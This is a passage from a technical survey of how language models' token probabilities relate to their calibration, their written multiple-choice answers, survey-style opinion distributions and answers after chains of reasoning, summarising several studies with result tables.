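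|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 69.1% | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 79.3% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 73.0% | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 83.2% | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 58.1% | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 74.5% | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. The researchers also ran the tuned models without the template to separate its effect from that of training. Training alone added an average of 13.1 points to the ECE, and the template added another 2.7.

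The template matters more when the model judges a proposed answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's. P(True) was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference was 26.8 points when the models described their confidence with a phrase such as "high" or "very low", which the researchers converted to a number. Moving the answer to the user's turn therefore improves calibration without retraining.

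Müller and colleagues studied how the probabilities change in models from five developers on four multiple-choice tests. Many of the instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question. If all the confidences are close to 100%, they can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) may still be low if the model is right nearly every time, so they recommend showing the full spread of confidences next to it.

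They also doubt that a higher temperature can correct these models' probabilities, because the relative sizes of such large gaps between logits are mostly noise. At a temperature of 2.5, a logit lead of 14, like those in the earlier tests with stated odds, still gives the top option 99.6% of the probability it shares with the second. Kadavath and colleagues had already warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature couldn't correct.

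### Calibration over meanings

The tests above use letters or a verdict of true or false. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether models are also calibrated when they answer in their own words. Their method, developed at Apple, has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question 50 times at temperature 1.
2. Group the replies that give the same answer, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count together.
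3. Take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence.
4. Check whether the answer of the largest group is right.

To test whether a model is calibrated over meanings, researchers can sample 50 replies to each question, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies say Paris, the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, the largest group's answer is right on 70% of the questions with that confidence. The confidence estimates the answer's total probability over all its wordings, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points at 70%.

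The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). The models had to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after a chain of thought. Every prompt included five worked examples in the required style. In total, the researchers ran more than 650 evaluations.

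Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Better-calibrated models were not more accurate, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size on questions with lettered options. Results were similar for phrases and sentences, which suggests that the wording of the answer makes little difference.

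Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. To see which kind of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of replies with one preferred over the other, was significantly miscalibrated.

Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they used a chain of thought. On GSM8K, their most common final answer was almost always right, but often only a modest majority of the replies reached it, or fewer than half. The same models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately. Instruction-tuned models with a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

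Underconfident here means that the share of the largest group is lower than the chance that this group is right. That share can still be the right probability for a user who reads only one reply. If the most common answer is right but only 60% of replies give it, a single reply is right 60% of the time. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the chance that one particular response is correct from the model's expected accuracy on the question. They find that calibration for one can differ from calibration for the other, so a study needs to state which it measures.

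### Why training on tokens can calibrate whole answers

Training a base model on tokens also rewards good probabilities for whole answers, although the training task isn't defined in terms of what answers mean. The training loss for a text is the negative sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which by the product rule equals the negative log-probability of the whole text.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could multiply the probability of every wording of its main answer by 6/7, and the probability of every other reply by 4/3. The two totals would change from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%. The relative probabilities of different wordings of the same answer would stay the same, so the wording has no effect on the comparison. The average loss per question would change by

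0.6 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.023

A miscalibrated model therefore has a higher loss than necessary. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no adjustment of this type can lower its loss. The proof works for any fixed rule for grouping answers.

The rest of the argument is less certain because it assumes that training on text finds every improvement of this kind that is easy for the model to learn. The researchers consider this plausible and cite partial theoretical support. But an adjustment to whole answers may be hard to learn, because the model can only apply it by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, beginning with the first. To do this, it must be able to predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed, though it doesn't have to identify the right one.

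This condition explains the pattern of results. A base model can usually predict the distribution of its short answers to a trivia question, but it often can't predict the result of a long calculation before writing it out. Reinforcement learning uses a different objective, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards, but doesn't rule it out.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition directly on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles. They trained a small add-on for each model to give the model's final answers immediately, with the same frequencies as in the 50 sampled replies. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on came close to those frequencies. The add-ons did worst with chains of thought, and with the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This correlation across the 15 combinations of model and answer style supports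 the theory, but it doesn't prove that the ability to match the frequencies causes calibration.

The theory also covers only the most common answer. A model can assign the right total probability to that answer and the wrong probabilities to all the others. When there are many possible answers, measuring the calibration of the whole distribution becomes impractical.

### Tests on longer answers in 2026

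Müller and colleagues extended this work to replies with several steps of scientific reasoning. They collected 685,000 replies from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, on tests ranging from simple arithmetic to graduate-level science. The average reply had 286 tokens on the easiest test and 2,403 on the hardest.

One study compared four ways to measure confidence. Agreement among ten replies to the same question closely tracked accuracy. P(True) was often near 100% whether or not the answer was right, and most models' stated confidence percentages were also unreliable. The fourth method multiplied the confidence values for individual tokens, and the product fell almost to zero on long replies, as expected when multiplying many numbers below one.

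Müller and colleagues measured something different from Nakkiran and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Nakkiran and colleagues found many instruction-tuned models overconfident, even when they used agreement among replies to measure confidence. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked the models to accept or reject each option separately, then counted how many replies reached the same verdict. With four options, the models should reject three, and rejecting a wrong option may be easier than finding an answer without a list.

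Their main comparison also used the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A model whose confidence is always 15 points too high can have a perfect correlation, so this measure can miss the overconfidence that the earlier study found. The researchers also report good results on calibration charts and ECE values, which test calibration more directly. Agreement between replies is still a poor guide when a model makes the same mistake in every reply.

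Developers can also train a model so that how often its replies agree matches how often they are right. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that rewards a reply partly for being correct and partly for being consistent with other replies. This training changes the model's answer distribution, while a temperature correction applied only to the reported probabilities does not.

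### From letters to explanations

If a model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, an engineer can use its probabilities to estimate its error rate on similar questions, as long as the prompt stays the same and the model answers immediately with a letter. The estimate may not hold for other multiple-choice tests. Müller and colleagues found much higher expected calibration error on mathematics and graduate-level science than on MMLU.

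Calibration on multiple-choice letters is weaker evidence about answers in the model's own words. Base models were also calibrated on short open questions, but researchers established this by sampling replies, not by extending the results for letters. The mathematics results also show that a model can be calibrated when it answers immediately but not when it reasons first, which a test on letters can't detect unless the model reasons before choosing a letter.

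The evidence on calibration over meanings is also limited. Nakkiran and colleagues used questions that can be answered with a name, a number or a short phrase, and their theory applies to questions that resemble the training text. They would expect worse calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found their largest models well calibrated on the same test with lettered answer options, so the format may matter as much as the subject.

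An explanation usually contains several claims, some of which can be right while others are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that calibration needs one confidence score and one judgment of correctness for each answer, and that researchers have no agreed definition of either for open-ended text. A calibrated 80% for the letter B means that B is right in about 80% of such cases. It does not include the chance that the model reached B through a false step. To measure that chance, researchers would first have to decide which errors make an explanation wrong.

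## Experiments comparing the probabilities with the answers models write

Researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the answers it writes when it can reply freely, whereas calibration tests compare them with the correct answers. With some instruction-tuned models, the letter with the highest first-token probability differs from the option chosen in the written answer on more than half of the multiple-choice questions.

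### How often the two disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six instruction-tuned models, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three models from Mistral AI. They used MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from Pew surveys. The survey questions included "Refused" as an option. They asked each question ten times, with the options in different orders. The models replied using greedy decoding, so each prompt had one written answer. The first-token answer was the option label with the highest probability at the first position.

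To identify which option each written reply gave, the researchers labelled 2,070 replies to the opinion questions by hand and trained a small Mistral model on most of them. The model matched the human labels on 99% of the remaining replies. A simple search for an option letter matched the human labels only 55% of the time.

They also varied how strictly the prompt asked for a letter:

- Low: select one of the listed options.
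- Medium: select one and give only a single letter.
- High: select one and start the answer with a single letter.
- Example: select one, following the format of a dummy question with the answer "C".

On the opinion questions, the mismatch within the Llama 2 family fell from 66.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The Mistral models generally had less mismatch. Moving from the low to the high instruction reduced the mismatch for every model except one version of Mistral 7B.

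The results on MMLU, with the medium instruction, followed the same pattern:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

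Accuracy scores don't show most of the disagreement between the first token and the text. Mixtral's two answers differ on 9.0% of the questions, but their accuracy scores are only 0.4 points apart. On some of those questions both answers are wrong, and on the rest the text is right almost as often as the first token is. Two methods with the same benchmark score can therefore give different results when they are used to measure a model's opinions.

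### Openers and refusals

Many of the mismatches arise because the reply doesn't begin with a letter. One prompt contained a question about how American colleges and universities compare with those in other developed countries, and an instruction to give only a single letter. The model began with "Sure!", then commented on the information in the question, and only then chose "C. Above average". Coverage is low here because the model seldom starts with a letter, so the most likely letter shows only how it would answer if it did.

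With greedy decoding, a model writes its most likely first token, so if that token is an option letter, the reply begins with that letter and normally chooses that option. Most mismatches must therefore come from prompts where the most likely first token was not a letter. By this reasoning, the smallest Llama 2 model began its reply with something other than a letter on at least about half of the MMLU questions. A few mismatches have other causes, such as a reply that begins with one option and then names another.

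Refusals are another common cause of mismatch between the first-token probabilities and the written answers. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 51.4% of the opinion questions, while the largest refused fewer than 10%. Wang and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it chose the "Refused" option or declined in its own words, for example by saying that it had no personal opinions. The first-token method can detect a choice of the "Refused" label, but it misses refusals in the model's own words because they begin with an ordinary word such as "I". A considerable share of the mismatch remained even without refusals.

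The smallest Llama 2 model also refused every MMLU question on "moral scenarios", which ask whether a character in a short story did something clearly wrong, so its written answers scored zero on this subject. The first-token method still assigned a letter to every question, and some of those letters were correct. It therefore overstated the accuracy a user would see on this subject, although it understated the model's accuracy on MMLU as a whole.

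The example prompt distorted the results in a different way. When the dummy question had the answer "C", the first-token method gave C for about 85% of the opinion questions with the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32.1% under the high instruction. The written answers were spread more evenly. Replacing the dummy answer with "A/B/C" moved both the first-token and the written answers towards A and B. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so any letter used in the example can bias the result.

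### How stable written answers are

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether written answers are also more robust to small changes in the question. It compared four models on MMLU. Google's Gemma 7B had the highest mismatch between its written answers and its first-token probabilities, at 56.8%. It answered 50.8% of the questions correctly in its text but only 30.2% by its first-token probabilities.

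Gemma usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", and the Llama 2 models began with a separate token for a space, so the researchers also read the letter probabilities at Gemma's third token and Llama 2's second. The answers taken from these probabilities were slightly more stable, but still less stable than the answers the models wrote, so reading at the wrong position explains only part of the difference.

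They then added typing errors, swapped words and shuffled the options, and calculated the entropy of the answers to each question, which is lower when the answers are more stable. Shuffling the options had the largest effect:

| Model | Mismatch | Entropy of first-token answers | Entropy of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
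| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Written answers were more stable than first-token answers for the three models with high mismatch, and equally stable for Mistral. A further test added the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". The first-token answer then changed on up to nearly 70% of the questions for Gemma and Llama 2, far more often than the written answer. For Mistral, both changed on about a quarter of the questions.

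For the two models with more than 50% mismatch, written answers also favored certain letters less than PriDe-corrected first-token answers did. Correcting the letter probabilities doesn't help much if they are for a reply the model wouldn't write.

However, refusals can make a model's written answers stable without being informative. The smallest Llama 2 model showed no letter preference in its written answers to the 895 moral-scenario questions because it refused every one. Refusals may also explain some of its high consistency on the opinion questions.

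### Errors in reading the written answer

Written answers are a useful standard only if someone can reliably tell which option a reply gives. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) checked this with eight instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four people labelled a total of 1,000 replies to questions from a corrected version of MMLU. The researchers compared these labels with the results of three automatic methods: the probabilities of the option letters after "Answer:", a search for fixed text patterns, and xFinder, a language model that other researchers had trained to extract answers.

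They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. On their scale, 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Free reply | Reasoning requested | Fixed format requested | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder (8B version) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
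| Second human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

All three automatic methods did worst on replies without a required format. The text patterns found no answer in 5.5% of the free-format replies to the full set of questions, and in 8.2% when the prompt asked for reasoning. If software counts such replies as wrong, the model's score falls for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

xFinder made different errors. One model reasoned that most Venus figurines came from Europe, then ended with "B. Africa". Human readers marked such replies as having no valid answer, but xFinder often accepted the final letter. To test this further, Molfese and colleagues created 1,000 replies whose reasoning contradicted the final answer, and another 1,000 that argued for several answers. The 8-billion-parameter xFinder recognised only 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second as invalid.

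The extractor can also answer the question itself. In one test, it received replies that didn't settle on any option. It assigned an option to 58.9% of them, and 68.2% of those assignments were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. An extractor that does this credits the tested model with knowledge its reply doesn't show.

Even with these errors, the letter probabilities agreed least with the human readers in every format where the researchers tested them. A measured mismatch of a few percent could come from the extractor, but Wang and colleagues' classifier made too few errors in its own test to explain mismatches above 50%.

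Requiring a fixed format makes answers easier to extract but can change them. On science and mathematics questions, average accuracy, based on answers extracted by xFinder, was 46.1% with free replies and 43.6% with a fixed format. Free replies let the models work through a problem before choosing an answer.

### Fixing the first words of the reply

Writing the start of the reply for the model can raise coverage by ruling out openers such as "Sure". Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, used the words "The correct answer is". They compared the most likely letter with the answers written by ten models from the Llama and Mistral families.

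With a fixed opening to the reply, the probabilities and the written answers agreed on 81.4% of MMLU questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, compared with 48.6% in *My Answer is C*, which didn't fix the opening. But for an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B model they agreed on only 39.2%, compared with 85% and 90% for the two versions in *My Answer is C*. The experiments used different prompts, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the fixed opening, but they do show that fixing it doesn't guarantee agreement.

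The results also varied by test. For the largest Llama 2 chat model, the most probable option matched the written answer on 84.5% of MMLU questions, 78.1% of TruthfulQA questions and 93.4% of questions from Belebele, a reading comprehension test. Scoring the full text of each option usually matched the written answers less often than scoring the letter. On TruthfulQA, the smallest Llama 2 chat model's written answers matched letter scoring 82.9% of the time and text scoring only 26.4%.

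Molfese and colleagues compared the letter probabilities after the fixed text "Answer:" with the answers the model wrote. The two agreed more closely when the prompt required that format (a kappa of 94.1) than when the model could reply freely (74.7). If the four letters are equally common, these values correspond to agreement on about 96% and 81% of the questions.

The reason is that a free reply can begin in many ways, and the answer can depend on the beginning. If o stands for an opening, then

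P(A) = Σ P(o) × P(A | o)

where the sum runs over all openings. Fixing the first words gives only one of the terms P(A | o). Suppose a model has three ways to begin its reply to an opinion question with two options:

| Opening | How often | Then chooses A | Then chooses B | Then refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is" | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| "Sure!" | 30% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| "I have no opinions" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
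| All replies | 100% | 28% | 22% | 50% |

When the reply is fixed to begin with "The answer is", A has a probability of 80%, with complete coverage. Without that opening, the model chooses A in 28% of all replies and 56% of the replies that choose an option. High coverage after a fixed opening therefore shows that the model follows the format, but not how it would answer without the opening.

When Lyu and colleagues added one to five worked examples to an English reading test, the probabilities matched the written answers less closely in all four models they tried. They concluded that probabilities from such prompts are a poor guide to how a model replies to a user who gives no examples.

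How much the opening matters depends on the task. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) made an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model start its solutions to school mathematics problems with each of its 20 most likely first tokens. The most likely token had an average probability of 65.3% and the 20th had 0.0013%, about 50,000 times less. But the solutions were correct 87.69% of the time with the most likely token and 85.41% with the 20th.

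In these problems, an unlikely opener such as "Initially" can lead to a sound solution, and the opener's probability is a poor predictor of whether the answer is right. Newer models show the same pattern. The instruction-tuned version of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 puts most of its probability on one opener, but its accuracy is nearly the same across the alternatives. The base version spreads its probability more widely, and its accuracy declines with less likely openers.

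The opener still affects the rest of the text. When Kim and No removed the first token and compared only what followed, solutions that started with a variety of openers differed more in meaning than ordinary samples did. Different solutions to a mathematics problem can reach the same correct answer, but an opinion question has no correct answer for the replies to converge on. The small effect on accuracy is therefore no evidence that a fixed opening leaves opinions unchanged.

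If a product always supplies the opening words of the reply, the token probabilities measured after those words are the right ones to use. To describe a chatbot that writes its own replies, the experimenter has to sample at least some of them and count the refusals.

### What direct probabilities can reveal

The experiments so far treat the written answer as the standard, but Hu and Levy (2023) argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that answers to a prompt can understate what a model has learned. They tested six models, including three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, on predicting words, judging which events are plausible and recognising grammatical sentences.

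For the grammar test, the direct method compares the probabilities of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In the prompted method, the researchers show the model both sentences, ask which is better English and compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" as answers. In another version, they show it one sentence, ask whether it is good English and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

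The direct method nearly always did as well as the prompted ones or better. The direct and prompted results also became less closely correlated as the prompts moved further from ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. A model may assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence and still fail to pick it out when asked. They conclude that such a failure doesn't prove the model lacks the knowledge.

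This is a good argument for measuring probabilities directly when the subject is language itself. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, so most effects of length and wording cancel out, which rarely happens with two explanations.

Hu and Levy's work is a weaker argument for the first-token method, because it gives no reason to prefer letter probabilities to written answers as a measure of the opinions a model expresses. When a model sees a survey question and a list of lettered options, the probability of "A" is already its response to a prompt, much like the probability of "1" in the grammar test. Hu and Levy also read both their direct and their prompted results from probabilities, so they didn't compare either with a written reply.

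### Newer models

The largest mismatches above come from models released in 2023 and early 2024, and newer models often follow a request for a single letter more reliably. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) tested models on choosing the moral of a fable from five options. In a small comparison on 100 fables, they scored both the first token the model wrote and the letter with the highest log-probability in each of three runs at temperature 1.

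GPT-4o scored 83.0% when graded on the token it wrote and 81.5% when graded on its log-probabilities. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% and 71.0%. These differences are within the variation between runs. But both scores come from the same position in the reply, so the comparison mainly tests whether sampling a letter gives a different score from taking the most probable one. It can't detect replies that start with one letter and then argue for another, and similar accuracy doesn't show that the two methods gave the same answer to each question.

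The same work shows that a large model can still have trouble with the format. DeepSeek V3 scored 70.6% with one worked example and 50.4% without one. Marcuzzo and colleagues attribute most of the drop to replies in an invalid format. They scored only the first token, so a correct choice later in the reply would have received no credit.

Experimenters therefore can't reliably tell from a model's size or release date whether its first-token probabilities match the answers it writes. Before relying on these probabilities from a new model, they can check by recording the coverage and having the model write full replies to a few hundred of the questions.

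### Sharpened distributions after instruction tuning

The letter probabilities and the written answers can agree perfectly and still not match the distribution a researcher wants. In the tests with stated odds described earlier, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same answer in at least 98% of the 200 calls for each of five sets of odds. When told to return 1 half the time and 5 half the time, it returned 1 in every call, so it avoided the excluded numbers 2, 3 and 4 but did not follow the odds.

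When the researchers changed the odds from 70/30 to 30/70, the model's answer switched from A to B, but it still didn't mix the two. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told to avoid 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

In these tests, the sharply peaked token probabilities correctly describe the model's behaviour. An estimate of 70/30 would be closer to the instructed split, but it would be wrong about how the model answers.

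Instruction tuning makes the problem worse in other model families as well as in OLMo 2. The table gives the average total variation distance from the requested odds for three pairs of models:

| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Not all further training has this effect. A version of the Qwen base model that its developers trained further on computer code, without instructions, had a distance of 0.17. Mistral's public description of its model mentions only training on example replies, not reinforcement learning from human feedback, so reinforcement learning can't be the sole cause.

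Jang and colleagues also scaled the change that instruction tuning makes to a model's parameters. In OLMo 2, applying the whole change from the first tuning stage raised the distance from 0.236 to 0.317, and applying 125% of it raised the distance to 0.410. Because the prompt stayed the same, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models that tuning causes the sharpening.

### Three ways to ask for a distribution

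A model that can't produce a distribution over many calls may still be able to describe it. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a model to estimate how a group of people would answer a survey:

- Log-probabilities: read the probability of each option's letter.
- Sequence: ask for 30 simulated answers in one reply, as a string of letters.
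- Stated percentages: ask the model to write the percentage for each option.

The experiments used questions from American and international opinion surveys, and from a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read certain books. Every prompt named a group, such as Democrats, and some also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers. The last column gives the log-probability results after temperature scaling.

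| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence | Log-probabilities | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |

The raw log-probabilities of all three models did worse than giving every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.363. Stated percentages did best for every model. The sequence method is at a disadvantage because even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

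Meister and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities underestimate how well models can represent a group's opinions. GPT-4's improvement after temperature scaling supports this, though scaling did little for Llama 3. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the options, so GPT-4's raw probabilities must have contained useful information about that order but put far too much weight on the top option.

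The three methods measure different things, however. At best, letter probabilities describe the model's answers in separate conversations. When the model writes a sequence of letters, it can see the ones it has already written and balance them, which it can't do across separate conversations. Stated percentages are the model's description of a population, and they may not match the answers it gives when someone asks for its own view.

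Jang and colleagues compared the percentages a model states with the answers it gives over repeated calls. They asked GPT-4o 100 survey questions, 100 times each, with a description of a different American to imitate each time. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the Pew results on average, while the percentages from a single request were 0.22 away. The single request was still closer when the descriptions matched the actual respondents. When they repeated the same question with the same description 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases.

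Some simulations need a separate answer for each imitated person. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls, which reduced the error by 21%. The pooled answers estimate the population better, but because the prompts differ, they no longer represent the model's answer distribution for any one prompt.

Even the best percentages that models state are only moderately accurate. On the American opinion and book questions, GPT-4's percentages differed from the survey results by 0.204, compared with 0.250 for the guesses of people recruited online. Meister and colleagues don't consider GPT-4's smaller error encouraging, since people are known to be poor at predicting the views of the opposing political party, and basing a survey on such guesses would be highly questionable.

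## Experiments on models that reason before answering

A reasoning model often ends its reply with a single letter, but applying the first-token method to that letter doesn't measure the model's answer distribution. The letter's probability is conditional on the chain of thought the model wrote before it, and that chain usually settles the choice. If someone asks the question again, the model writes a different chain, which may lead to a different letter.

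### The sum over chains of thought

If z is a chain of thought and a is a final answer, the answer distribution is

P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(a | x, z)

where the sum runs over every chain the model could write. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, build a training method on this sum. They note that it differs from the probability of the same answer when the model doesn't think first, and that nobody can compute it exactly, because there are far too many chains.

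Three quantities are easy to confuse here, since each is a set of percentages over the same letters:

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer with no reasoning | Close the reasoning section while it is empty and read the letters | The model with its reasoning switched off |
| Label probability after one chain | Let the model reason once, then read the letters | What follows from that one chain |
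| Sum over chains | Let the model reason many times and combine the results | How often the model gives each answer |

For a model that never reasons, the three are equal.

### Ten chains

Suppose a reasoning model answers a two-option question ten times at temperature 1. Seven of its chains of thought support A and three support B, and after each chain the model assigns 99% probability to the letter that chain supports.

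| Chains | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven that favour A | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Three that favour B | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Average over all ten | 0.696 | 0.304 |

The estimated answer distribution is about 70/30, but an experimenter who runs the model once sees near certainty, whichever chain the model writes. All of the uncertainty comes from which chain it writes. Coverage doesn't reveal the problem, because it is close to 100% every time.

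When a language model acts as a judge, its distribution over ratings narrows if it explains its reasoning first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured the standard deviation of the judge's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On one test set where GPT-4o compared two replies, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with a brief one first. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215. The researchers attribute the change to the model committing to one version of the reasoning. They used greedy decoding to generate each explanation, so their figures leave out any disagreement between explanations. A judge with a standard deviation of 0.002 could still change its verdict if it sampled a new explanation.

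*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) amplified the effect in models that answer questions about images. The model answered, then reasoned and answered again with its earlier reasoning and answer still in the conversation. After one such round, the log-probability of its answer was close to zero, which corresponds to a probability near one. In ordinary replies, reasoning chains that mentioned the predicted answer more often tended to end with higher confidence in that answer, even when it was wrong.

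### Why averaging the probabilities helps so little

After sampling ten chains, an experimenter can either count the final letters or average the ten label probabilities. Averaging should be more precise because it removes the randomness of sampling the final letter. This is an example of Rao-Blackwellization, the principle that replacing a random result with its conditional average never increases the variance. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies the same principle to estimating KL divergence.

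How much it helps depends on where the variance comes from. If p is the overall share of A and q is its probability after a particular chain, then

p(1 − p) = variance of q between chains + average of q(1 − q)

Averaging removes only the variance from drawing the letter, which in the example is 0.0099 of a total of 0.2116. The other 0.2017 comes from differences between chains. With ten chains, averaging lowers the standard error from 14.5 percentage points to 14.2, about the same reduction as running 5% more chains.

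The gain from averaging is large only when the answer is still uncertain after the reasoning chain. If A had a probability of 0.8 after half of the chains and 0.6 after the other half, its overall share would again be 70%, but averaging these probabilities would reduce the standard error from 14.5 percentage points to 3.2.

Reading probabilities can give a noisier estimate than sampling when the final answer has many wordings. Zhou and colleagues compared two ways to estimate the chance of a correct answer after a given chain of reasoning. One picks a wording at random from a list of n correct ones and multiplies its probability by n. The other samples answers and counts the correct ones. With a single correct wording, the first method has no sampling error. But if there are ten correct wordings, and the model gives one of them a probability of 70% and the rest zero, the first method returns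 zero in nine draws out of ten. Its variance per draw is 4.41, against 0.21 for sampling. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose to sample.

### Counting final answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of reasoning, discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. With 40 chains per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

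They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole reply, but accuracy was only 59.9%. Sampling already supplies the weights P(z | x) in the sum, so plain counting is the right way to use the samples. A chain that is twice as likely as another already turns up twice as often, and weighting it by its probability makes it count four times as much. Length-normalised weights gave 74.1%, almost the same as plain counting, because the normalised probabilities were all close to each other.

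Self-consistency returns one answer, but its vote counts estimate the whole answer distribution under the sampling settings used. PaLM was sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. In the example, the vote returns A, but a user would get B in about three conversations out of ten. Ten chains are too few for a precise estimate, since seven A's out of ten are compatible with a true share from about 40% to 89%. A standard error of 5 percentage points requires 84 chains, or 420,000 tokens if each chain has 5,000.

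*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) targets a sharpened distribution over answers. Each answer's probability is summed over all reasoning chains that lead to it, and these totals are raised to a power and rescaled. With a power of 4, a 70/30 split between two answers becomes 96.7/3.3. As the power grows, all the probability moves to the most common answer, so self-consistency, which picks that answer, is the limiting case.

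An earlier technique, power sampling, sharpens the probabilities of complete replies instead. In the earlier example, "no" has one wording with probability 0.2, and "yes" has eight with probability 0.1 each. Raising each reply's probability to the fourth power and renormalizing gives "no" 66.7%, although the model answers "yes" 80% of the time. Adding up the wordings of each answer before applying the power gives "yes" 99.6%. Different reasoning chains that lead to the same answer split its probability just as different wordings do.

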